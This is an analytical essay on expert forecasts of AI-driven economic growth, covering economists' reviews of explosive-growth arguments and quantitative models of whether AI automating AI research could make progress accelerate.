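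Cunningham argued that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about what AI will be able to do. Daron Acemoglu, for example, expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because he thinks it can do few valuable tasks reliably in the near future. Trammell and Korinek's models of explosive growth start from machines that can do everything, so both analyses could be right about the case they consider.

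Karger and colleagues found the opposite. In their data, experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and much less about how soon it will exist. According to a thread on the survey, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), only 5.2 percent of the variance lies between scenarios.

A simplified calculation shows how such a small share can arise. Suppose growth averages 3.5 percent in a rapid scenario with a probability of 14 percent, and 2.4 percent otherwise. The difference between scenarios adds 0.14 × 0.86 × 1.1², or about 0.15, to the variance of growth. If forecasts within each scenario have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, they add 1.5², or 2.25. The difference between scenarios then accounts for 6 percent of the total variance. If growth in the rapid scenario averaged 15 percent instead, that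 share would be 89 percent.

The small share therefore largely reflects the respondents' belief that even very capable AI has moderate effects, so it isn't separate evidence for that belief. Some disagreement about capabilities also remains within each scenario. Two people who both assume rapid progress up to 2030 may expect AI to do quite different things by 2049, and their growth forecasts for that year will differ accordingly. Karger and colleagues also treated growth above 10 percent as 10 percent when they pooled the forecasts, which hides much of the difference between optimists and everyone else.

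Members of the same group can also disagree widely about capabilities. One of the superforecasters, who writes Bayesian Investor, reports that he gave rapid progress a 49 percent chance on equivalent questions in a related survey. The superforecasters' average was below 13 percent.

How much weight economists' forecasts deserve may depend on whether they are predicting AI progress or its effects. In *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, Krugman writes that economists in general don't know enough about the technology to make an informed judgement. If he is right, the 14 percent probability they give to rapid progress deserves no special weight, though the superforecasters' similar figure gives it some support. Economists' forecast of what would follow from rapid progress is closer to their expertise, but it also goes beyond their experience.

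### Two economists review a forecast of explosive growth

Written reviews are more useful than medians here because they can show which step of an argument people reject. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Tom Davidson's June 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, estimated at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause growth of 30 percent a year or more this century. Davidson asked economists to review it and published their comments.

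Benjamin Jones wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* with two other economists, and so had helped work out the conditions under which growth explodes. He accepted that growth had accelerated greatly since the nineteenth century, and thought AI could in theory speed it up again by automating production or research. Still, he considered growth of 30 percent very unlikely.

Davidson took the tenfold rise in leading economies' growth, from about 0.3 to 3 percent a year, as some precedent for another tenfold rise. Jones first objected that the ratio depends on the early growth rate, which nobody knows well. If that rate was 0.03 percent, growth rose a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make growth of 300 percent conceivable. In either case growth rose by about 3 percentage points, and there is no precedent for a rise of 30 points.

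Davidson granted that the ratio was sensitive to the ancient figure, but he imagined two economists in 1600. One notes that growth has already risen from 0.03 to 0.3 percent and won't rule out 3 percent. The other objects that growth has never risen by more than 0.3 points. The first economist was right. The example is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses 30 percent growth because it sounds absurd. But Davidson chose a date shortly before a great acceleration, and an economist who made the same argument in 1900 would have allowed for another one that has not yet happened.

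Davidson's own tests in the Open Philanthropy report partly support Jones's objection. When he fitted Roodman's equation to data from 10,000 BC to the present, the median date for an explosion was 2043. With data only up to 1600 it was 2951, and with data only from 1800 it was 2213, though he warned that the equation fits the recent data badly. He also built a model that draws at random from past changes in growth between one doubling of world output and the next, favouring recent changes. Its median date was 2093 with all the data, 2166 with the early data alone and 2302 with the modern data alone. The early explosion dates therefore depend heavily on the acceleration between 1600 and 1800.

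Benjamin Jones also pointed out that growth of 30 percent a year would make people about 700 times as rich over 25 years (he rounded this up to 1,000). He argued that replacing aeroplanes with something hundreds of times as productive would require new infrastructure and make existing aircraft, skills and businesses worthless, so their owners would try to block the change. Davidson answered that one permissive region could grow explosively, and that others would follow it or fall far behind.

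Davidson also suggested a way to reach high incomes without any new infrastructure. World output per person was about $10,000 a year, and some people already consumed more than $1 million. Raising everyone to that level would increase output a hundredfold, which takes about 18 years at 30 percent annual growth. Jones replied that this is a different process from the one in growth models. Most countries have failed to adopt technology that already exists, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and Davidson had not explained how AI would solve those problems. Rich people also buy a lot of other people's time, and there isn't enough of it for everyone to do the same unless machines are an acceptable substitute.

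Jones and Davidson came closest to a measurable disagreement when they calculated what would happen if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive. Jones said income would rise by 50 percent, using what he called the usual parameter for bottlenecks. Davidson said output would quadruple, using what he believed to be a standard value. Davidson's figure corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of two thirds, while Jones's implies an elasticity of about 0.37. Both used the same formula, so better measurements of the elasticity could narrow their disagreement.

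Some of Jones's examples also challenge an assumption that elasticities don't capture. In most models of full automation, an economy can get more of anything by adding machines. Jones pointed out that self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them doesn't get anyone to work faster and may cause traffic jams. Faster travel requires an invention. In research, a machine with a brilliant theory might still have to wait years for a new particle collider. These objections are specific enough to check industry by industry.

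By the end of the exchange, Jones found 30 percent growth for a limited period, perhaps a decade, more plausible than he had found sustained growth at that rate. A century of it would multiply income by about 250 billion. His "very unlikely" therefore applied mainly to a long period of such growth, and Davidson agreed that it becomes less plausible the longer it is assumed to last.

Anton Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, was more sympathetic. He thought economists should take accelerating growth seriously over periods that matter to people, although physical limits must eventually stop it. He agreed that growth speeds up if the inputs an economy can accumulate have increasing returns, and suggested watching whether the economy was getting closer to that condition.

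However, Korinek distrusted extrapolation from any growth record. His analogy was the size of living things, which stayed microscopic for billions of years and then increased rapidly up to the dinosaurs. Someone who projected that trend would have expected animals tall enough to reach the Moon. He thought there was a significant chance that neither steady nor accelerating growth models would describe the future.

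Korinek also disagreed with a common criticism of steady-growth models, that they work only if a parameter has exactly the right value. He replied that any theory with predictive power, including Newtonian physics, imposes strict conditions on the world. A theory should be judged by whether its conditions are plausible and fit the evidence. The same reply applies to Yudkowsky's claim that only exactly the right law of diminishing returns would keep an AI's growth steady.

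Korinek's most unusual objection was to the measure of growth, since official statistics count what people consume and invest. He imagined an island of people who sell oil to an island of AIs and buy services in return. The AI economy nearly doubles every year, but human output grows slowly because the AIs' services are a small part of what people buy and oil keeps getting more expensive. A forecast of modest growth could then be correct and still miss the most important change, which is the growth of the AI economy.

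Fast productivity growth might also not lead to similar growth in output, because people might choose to work less. If real wages rise by 10 percent a year, a worker's wage nearly quadruples between the ages of 21 and 35, and many people might then retire. This objection is much weaker if machines do most of the work, since output no longer depends on how long people work. It would then matter whether people wanted ever more machines and the things they make.

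In a later comment, Davidson acknowledged that two reviewers considered explosive growth much less likely than he did. He saw some value in knowing why they disagreed, because this made it less likely that his report had missed a major consideration. A few reviewers can't represent the profession, but readers can examine their arguments without trusting their authority.

### How the assumptions became respectable

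Hanson's model first circulated in 1998. In 2015, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network of academic economists, issued Nordhaus's paper on an economic singularity as a working paper. In 2017 it issued another, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which appeared in a University of Chicago Press volume in 2019. In both papers, as in Hanson's model, machines can replace people. Davidson's report lists all three papers among the works he had studied most closely.

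NBER working papers don't go through peer review, and their authors were already prominent, so we can't infer from these cases how journals would treat an unknown author who made the same assumption. But economists who know the field have received the work warmly. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, had two economists assess the paper by Aghion and colleagues. Seth Benzell gave it 80 out of 100 and thought its treatment of saving could be stronger. Philip Trammell gave it 92 and called it the best economics paper so far on what may be the most important subject in history. Trammell works on the same subject, so his enthusiasm is hardly typical of the profession.

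The Open Philanthropy report also describes a loop much like Yudkowsky's, using a small model with two kinds of technology. One kind makes AI systems cheaper to build, and the other raises output in general. AI systems do the research on both. As AI systems get cheaper, more of them can be built, and they find further ways to lower the cost. In the notation used here, growth accelerates if β for the first kind of technology is below 1, however steeply returns diminish in the rest of the economy. Computer chips would meet this condition, though they are only one part of what an AI system costs.

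Yudkowsky's prediction was therefore partly wrong. Economists have been willing to include machine workers, and even machine researchers, in growth models. Most seem to reject the forecasts that follow from assuming such machines will soon replace people completely. Some of this resistance comes from the weight economists give to weak links, which Coey considers the main reason they disagree with AI optimists.

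### Do experts undervalue new ideas?

If experts tend to mark down anything new, their doubts about machine intelligence are weaker evidence. The best experiment on this comes from medicine. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl randomly assigned 150 research proposals to 142 expert reviewers, who each scored 15 without seeing the applicants' names. The team measured novelty by how often a proposal combined medical keywords that earlier papers had never combined. Highly novel proposals received lower scores.

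Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own speciality. This complicates Hanson's appeal to specialists, because a growth economist might judge a new growth model more severely than a labour economist would. Specialists may be too harsh, or they may see real flaws that others miss. The experiment can't tell which, because it measured scores and not whether the proposed research would have succeeded. For the same reason, it can't show that the novel proposals deserved higher scores.

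In *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan tracked citations to research articles published in 2001 across all sciences. They counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely to become one of the most cited 1 percent, but they took longer to get there and appeared in less prestigious journals. Their citation counts also varied more, so novelty raised the risk of being ignored as well as the chance of great success.

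These findings suggest that early reactions undervalue some new work. However, the study covers only published papers, so it omits novel papers that reviewers kept from being published. Citations measure influence, and a mistaken paper can also be influential. And citing an unusual pair of references is a much milder kind of novelty than assuming an economy of machine workers.

The best-known evidence for economics is a collection of stories. Joshua Gans and George Shepherd (1994), in *How Are the Mighty Fallen*, asked more than 140 leading economists whether journals had rejected their work, and over 60 replied. Most reported rejections, some of papers that later became classics. Three journals turned down George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"*, which explains how markets can fail when sellers know more than buyers and later helped him win a Nobel prize. Two considered it trivial, and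 the third, according to Akerlof, objected that economics would be different if the paper were right.

Such a reply contains no information about whether the paper is right. But we can't learn from the collection how often editors make this mistake, because nobody collects the papers that were rightly rejected. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that journals receive 200 papers with strange assumptions, ten of them sound, and that referees reject six of the sound papers and 180 of the others. Only 3 percent of the rejected papers were sound, compared with 29 percent of the accepted ones, so the referees' judgement was useful, even though a historian could later write an article about the six sound papers they rejected.

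Akerlof offered an explanation for some of these mistakes in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020). He argued that economists reward "hard" work, meaning work with precise methods, and neglect important questions that only "softer" methods can address. He thought this bias helped explain why the profession paid too little attention to the dangers that led to the 2008 financial crisis. His case rests mostly on argument and examples, so it doesn't show how large the bias is.

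If Akerlof is right, the bias would favour Hanson's model over Yudkowsky's for reasons unrelated to their truth. Hanson's model has the prices, wages and steady growth rate that economists expect, whereas Yudkowsky relied mostly on a thought experiment.

### Complaints from outside, and a defence

Some AI researchers think that economists' training misleads them here. In *Applying Traditional Economic Thinking to AGI* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes applies two familiar economic principles to machines that can do any job. The first is that when the number of workers rises, people eventually find new work for them, so wages hold up. The second is that when demand for a manufactured product rises, firms eventually make it more cheaply, so its price falls. Such a machine is both a worker and a manufactured product. Byrnes argues that economists must either give up one of the principles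 or accept that the number of these machines, and with it the economy, would grow extraordinarily fast.

This is a good criticism of anyone who reassures human workers with the first principle alone. It is weaker against growth theory, where models of full automation already allow an economy to manufacture its workers.

In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Jan Kulveit, who studies AI risk at Charles University in Prague, makes the more general complaint that economists change a few parameters in their models but assume that the structure of society survives, including property rights and an economy that serves human consumers. The complaint applies to Hanson's model as much as to cautious ones, since its machines work for investors who keep their property. Korinek's two islands show that economists can drop such assumptions. But each assumption they drop also removes some of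 the evidence they could use to test the result, and Kulveit's criticism doesn't replace that evidence.

Economists can defend their scepticism by pointing to the many bold claims that came to nothing. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Anyone who ignored him and forecast ordinary growth for 1985 did well. Scepticism has been an easy and reliable way to judge predicted dates like this one. But because Simon's machines didn't arrive, the episode provides no evidence of how they would have affected growth.

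### When is a dismissal evidence?

An expert's rejection of a model is evidence against it to the extent that the expert would have been less likely to reject a sound one. If referees reject 95 percent of unfamiliar models, whether or not they are sound, a rejection does not change the odds that a model is sound. The objection that no economy has ever grown this fast has nearly the same problem, because it applies equally to correct and incorrect models of an unprecedented acceleration. It can justify a low starting probability, but repeating it after reading the model adds no further evidence.

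An economist's dismissal is much stronger evidence if it comes with the assumption that fails and the data against it. Jones gives both when he objects to past ratios, because he identifies a poorly known ancient growth rate on which the argument depends. He also gives both in his calculation about bottlenecks, although the elasticity it needs comes from economies in which people still did most of the work. His remark that 30 percent growth is hard to imagine lacks this support, and people in 1600 would have found today's economy hard to imagine too.

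The reason economists most often gave Karger and colleagues for expecting modest growth was slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to affect productivity noticeably, which is evidence against the explosive models' assumption that firms put new machines to work almost at once. It is unclear whether the causes of those delays apply to AI. Firms had to rebuild their factories before electric motors were much use, whereas they can start using a new AI model within days, though they may take years to reorganize their work around it. Economists can measure that delay now, and if it turns out to be short, they will have to withdraw the objection.

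## What do the first data on AI doing AI research show?

In 2008 computers did no research of their own, so Hanson and Yudkowsky had no data on the loop they were arguing about, in which AI improves AI. By 2026 AI companies were using their systems to write code, run experiments and look for cheaper ways to train the next system. Some of these companies have published figures on this work, and economists have begun to use the figures to estimate quantities that were assumptions in the 2008 models.

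### What AI companies report

The figure closest to a measure of automated research comes from Anthropic. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) reports that the company's AI system, Claude, led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains that Anthropic sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders can't check the ratings because the company published only totals. People still supervise the work that Claude leads.

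Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several other company figures.

| Company | What it measured | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About eight times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Researchers' own estimate of how much more productive Claude makes them | About fourfold |
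| Anthropic | How often Claude makes a better research decision than a human researcher | 64 percent in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing power that goes to AI systems writing code | Up 100-fold in six months |

Only some of these figures concern progress. An engineer who merges eight times as many lines may be writing longer programs or more tests, and a company can write a lot of code for experiments that fail. The 100-fold rise at OpenAI measures the company's spending on AI labour, not the results. To rise that much, the share must have started below 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

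OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. People still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

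The independent evidence is less impressive. In an early 2026 survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and employs Cunningham, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. METR's 2025 study of experienced programmers found that AI slowed them down.

METR also gave AI agents the real research problem of speeding up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors ran out of ideas much more slowly, and their work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup. This test is more informative than a count of lines of code because it measures progress directly, but the agents' results come from a single run.

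### The loop and its threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, research effort makes algorithms more efficient, so developers need less computing power to train a system of a given ability. More efficient algorithms lead to more capable systems, which add to research effort.

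The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. In the notation used here, acceleration sustains itself if

(λ/β) × c × u > 1

The ratio λ/β measures how much algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1 percent. The elasticity c measures how much capability responds to better algorithms, and u measures how much research effort responds to capability. The product c × u has the same role as s in the rule R = A^s, which described how strongly chip research depends on computing power.

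In steady growth, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled every year, so λ/β is 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a system's results on many benchmarks into one number. Across past models, the index rises by about 4.5 points with each doubling of the computing power used for training. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, because it lets developers do twice as much with the same chips. This gives a value of 6.5 for c on their scale.

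Nobody has measured u, so they calculated the threshold above which progress would accelerate. With λ/β at 1, it is 1/6.5, or about 15 percent more research effort for each additional point on the index. If algorithms become twice as efficient and the index rises by 4.5 points, research effort doubles at this threshold. Further progress has also become twice as hard, so the pace stays the same.

Cunningham and colleagues then compared this threshold with a rough estimate of the loop's strength. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not yet found a clear gain from using AI. If research productivity has since risen fourfold, each point added about 9 percent to productivity. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by just under half, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. They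 conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration, although the loop seems to be getting stronger.

A loop below the threshold still amplifies progress. At a strength of 0.56, each improvement leads to further, ever smaller improvements with a limited total. In the long run, 1 percent more research effort from outside would improve algorithms by about 2.3 percent instead of 1.

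### How firm is the comparison?

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the estimates Cunningham and colleagues cite range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The next table shows their result recalculated for each estimate, with c still at 6.5, research effort still tripling every year, and the same fourfold gain in productivity. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text.

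| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Threshold per index point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 42 percent | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 18 percent | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining, the value they use | 15 percent | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 13 percent | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training, a newer estimate | 7 percent | 1.2 |

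With the last estimate, the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself, but only if researchers are also right about their fourfold productivity gain. If AI has only doubled their productivity, the upper end of METR's survey, the loop has a strength of 0.6 even in the last row.

The fourfold figure describes only people's work, but research also needs computing power for experiments. One estimate puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the company divides its budget sensibly between staff and chips, each one's share of the cost is a fair guide to its contribution. A fourfold increase in labour would then raise total research effort by only about 60 percent, or 3 percent per index point, and the loop would have a strength of 0.2 with the values that Cunningham and colleagues use. This is the largest of the corrections, and it weakens the loop.

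Nine percent is an average over 16 points, and it may understate recent gains because AI may have become useful only recently. Suppose productivity rose to 1.5 times its original level over the first ten points and to four times the original level over the last six. Each of the last six points would then have added about 18 percent, slightly above the threshold. The calculation also combines figures for different models, since the 16 points belong to Claude Opus 4.8 and the fourfold estimate comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview.

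The loop was probably too weak in mid-2026 to accelerate without more chips and staff. Nobody can say how quickly it is approaching the threshold, because the only estimate of u is an average over more than a year.

Even above the threshold, the acceleration could be short. Suppose two processes each use half of training's computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Once AI has cut that process's computing needs to almost nothing, training needs about half as much computing power, and further improvements to the process save little more. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also consider it plausible that AI will get much better at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimizing code, while improving more slowly at work that matters to the rest of the economy.

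### Three models that change the loop

Many earlier models assume that AI does all the research. In these models, which Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so research effort rises in step with efficiency and c × u is 1. Only λ/β then matters, and one can estimate it by comparing the past growth of algorithm quality with the growth of research inputs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes this comparison and concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so progress would accelerate.

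Forethought's conclusion is about what would happen after full automation, so it is compatible with a loop of 0.56 today. But if λ/β is exactly 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, full automation would be just enough to keep growth exponential.

Three models from 2026 change different parts of this account. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects AI research to the rest of the economy. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) adds the time each round of improvement takes. Tadepalli separates the range of tasks AI can do from the cost of having AI do them.

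| Model | What decides the result | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Whether all the loops together outweigh diminishing returns | Growth becomes infinite within six years in one simulation |
| Ord | Whether the time for each round can shrink towards zero | Growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite |
| Tadepalli | How quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a given level of performance | AI progress accelerates in 49 percent of simulated cases |

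In Davidson and colleagues' model, progress in one field can make research in another more productive, and higher output can pay for more research. Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate growth separately can therefore do so together. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that software and chips each have a loop of strength 0.7. If a 1 percent improvement in either speeds progress in the other by 0.4 percent, the combined strength is 1.1, and growth accelerates. If the effect on the other field is only 0.2 percent, the combined strength is 0.9, and growth slows.

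In their simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of research in other fields. It forecasts what would follow from full automation, and Anthropic's figure of 26 percent is well short of that. The financial part of the loop also works differently at present. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their spending with investors' money, so the loop depends on investors' expectations as well as AI's earnings.

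Ord considers the generation time, which is how long one improvement takes to produce the next. Models like Yudkowsky's treat improvement as continuous, but a company has to design, train and test a system before that system can help build its successor. If each round takes at least a week, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, so growth can't become infinite by then, no matter how much each round achieves.

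If each round doubles a system's ability, the first takes a year, and every later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, ability becomes infinite after ten years. If no round can take less than three months, the rounds reach that minimum after about seven and a half years, when ability is about 8,000 times its starting level. After that, ability grows exponentially, but still by a factor of 16 a year.

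Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily short. Improving the software around a model may take seconds, but developing a better way to pretrain models takes months, and developing a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades. This is a strong argument against growth to literal infinity, which Yudkowsky didn't predict either. It is less informative about how far a system would get before reaching the limit.

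Ord also warns that accelerating growth may look hyperbolic when it isn't. If a measure of ability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, the growth is faster than exponential. But if the rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, ability never reaches infinity at a finite date, as it would under hyperbolic growth.

### Cheaper AI or more capable AI?

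Tadepalli objects to models in which enough weak researchers can replace one excellent researcher. In his model, research consists of many tasks, only some of which AI can do. Capability is the share AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does with a given amount of computing power.

Sustained acceleration requires AI's capability and efficiency both to improve quickly enough. Suppose a laboratory has 100 people and enough computing power to do the work of another 900. However many tasks AI learns, the laboratory cannot do more than the work of 1,000 people, because the same chips have to cover all the tasks. If AI comes to need almost no computing power but can do only half the tasks, the tasks left to people limit the total to the work of about 590 people, assuming Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution of 0.61.

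For efficiency, he divides its growth rate by that of research staff and gets 1.07, barely above the required value of 1. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of its growth to better software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The resulting value for capability is 3.45, well above the required 1.

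Because all these inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli drew them at random 200,000 times from plausible ranges. The efficiency condition held in 56 percent of draws, the capability condition in 85 percent, and both in 49 percent. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of draws. Both conditions held in 85 percent of the draws in the top fifth for efficiency growth, and in none of those in the bottom fifth.

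Anthropic's index offers a rough check on the capability figure. At Tadepalli's rate, the share of work that only people can do should fall by about 72 percent in six months. The share that Claude did not lead fell by only about a quarter, from at least 99 percent to 74. Counting all the work Claude did not lead as work that only people can do lowers his capability figure from 3.45 to about 0.8, below the required value. This probably understates capability, since Claude may be able to do tasks that people still lead. But the difference is large enough to cast doubt on METR's test tasks as a guide to work inside a laboratory.

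Experiments are a bigger omission. Tadepalli's model counts the computing power that runs AI researchers but, as he acknowledges, not the computing power they would need to test their ideas. If this were included, progress could slow down even if both conditions held.

### Why the record fits several answers

Staff and chips have increased while algorithms have improved. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. If people and chips both triple, research effort triples whether people contribute 90 percent of it or 10 percent, so their shares can't be inferred from this record. The shares would matter if AI suddenly supplied ten times as much labour and the number of chips stayed the same. Under a simple production function, research effort would rise eightfold if labour's share were 90 percent, but only by a quarter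 if it were 10 percent.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to separate the two by studying how companies responded when the relative prices of labour and computing power changed. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Measures of algorithmic progress have a similar problem, because researchers usually count any improvement that computing power doesn't explain. In one reconstruction that Tadepalli cites, algorithms became 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training account for a factor of 2,700, and only the remaining factor of 2.6, or about 9 percent a year, was independent of scale. If AI had to improve itself with a fixed number of chips, progress might therefore be much slower than the historical rate. Cunningham and colleagues question this inference too, because researchers may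 have looked for methods that suit large computers in the expectation of having them.

Benchmark gains are also hard to interpret when systems approach a perfect score, because fewer points are left to gain. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that AI research has diminishing returns because yearly gains on MMLU, a widely used test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending grew almost fivefold. On a test with a maximum score of 100, going from 60 to 76.1 removes 40 percent of a system's errors and going from 90 to 93.6 removes 36 percent, so the smaller gain may represent almost as much progress. Returns to AI research may well be falling, but yearly gains would shrink near the maximum score even if returns were constant.

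METR's time horizon has no such ceiling in principle, but the longest tasks in the current suite take a person about 16 hours. Ord points out that an infinite horizon would mean only that a system never fails at tasks of this kind. Such a system might still lack creativity or learn slowly from new experience.

### Experiments that could tell them apart

The most useful experiment would measure u directly. A company could randomly give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, then compare how much each group improves the next system. If the models differ by four points on the index, a gain of roughly 80 percent would be close to the threshold, and a gain of 10 percent would be far below it. The comparison should cover whole research projects, because a team that writes code twice as fast may just wait longer for its experiments.

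A second experiment would give teams random amounts of labour and computing power. Suppose doubling the researchers raises progress by 10 percent, doubling the chips raises it by 60 percent, and doubling both raises it by 100 percent. AI researchers would then be of little use without more chips. If doubling the researchers alone raised progress by 80 percent, a shortage of chips would be a much smaller obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that such trials are expensive and suggest using AI labour instead of extra staff or, cheaper still, asking managers what they expect from each change. Managers' guesses would be weaker evidence, but companies already base expensive decisions on them.

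Researchers could also train old and new algorithms at several sizes to find out which improvements still work on small computers. They could measure efficiency by recording each year how much computing power a system needs to reach the same test score. Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast efficiency changes would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about his result, more than knowing all his other inputs together.

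Companies already have much of the remaining information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ord wants them to report their generation times. These figures would not establish what happens once AI does all the research, because the elasticities could change before then, but repeated measurements would show whether they are rising, and how fast.

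### Moore's Researchers and steady growth

The dependence of research on its own product, the least familiar part of Yudkowsky's model in 2008, now has a rough measurement. His guess about Intel's human engineers implied an s of about 0.01, and his uploads had an s of 1. For AI research in 2026, the comparable figure is about 0.56 if the fourfold gain is accurate, and about 0.2 after allowing for the cost of experiments. The loop he described exists, but it still depends mostly on people and new chips.

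The data give less support to his prediction of hyperbolic growth. The chip industry's record suggested a β of about 0.2, low enough to allow considerable acceleration. If λ is 1, the figures for AI algorithms imply a β of about 1, so even AI researchers that depended entirely on the technology they were improving would produce only exponential growth. If large teams waste much of their effort, so that λ is 0.5, the same data imply a β of 0.5. Growth could then be hyperbolic if AI researchers became faster instead of more numerous and their equipment kept up. No AI company has published the comparison between faster and more numerous researchers that could settle this.

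The record of AI algorithms looks steady, which fits Hanson's expectation that the many loops in an economy add up to steady exponential growth. But efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled every year, so the steadiness may come entirely from the growth of staff and computing power, and it is weak evidence about what the loop would do without that growth. A shortage of electricity or money could test this by stopping the growth. At a loop strength of 0.56, each further doubling of efficiency would then slow progress by about a quarter, whereas at 1.2 progress would keep accelerating.
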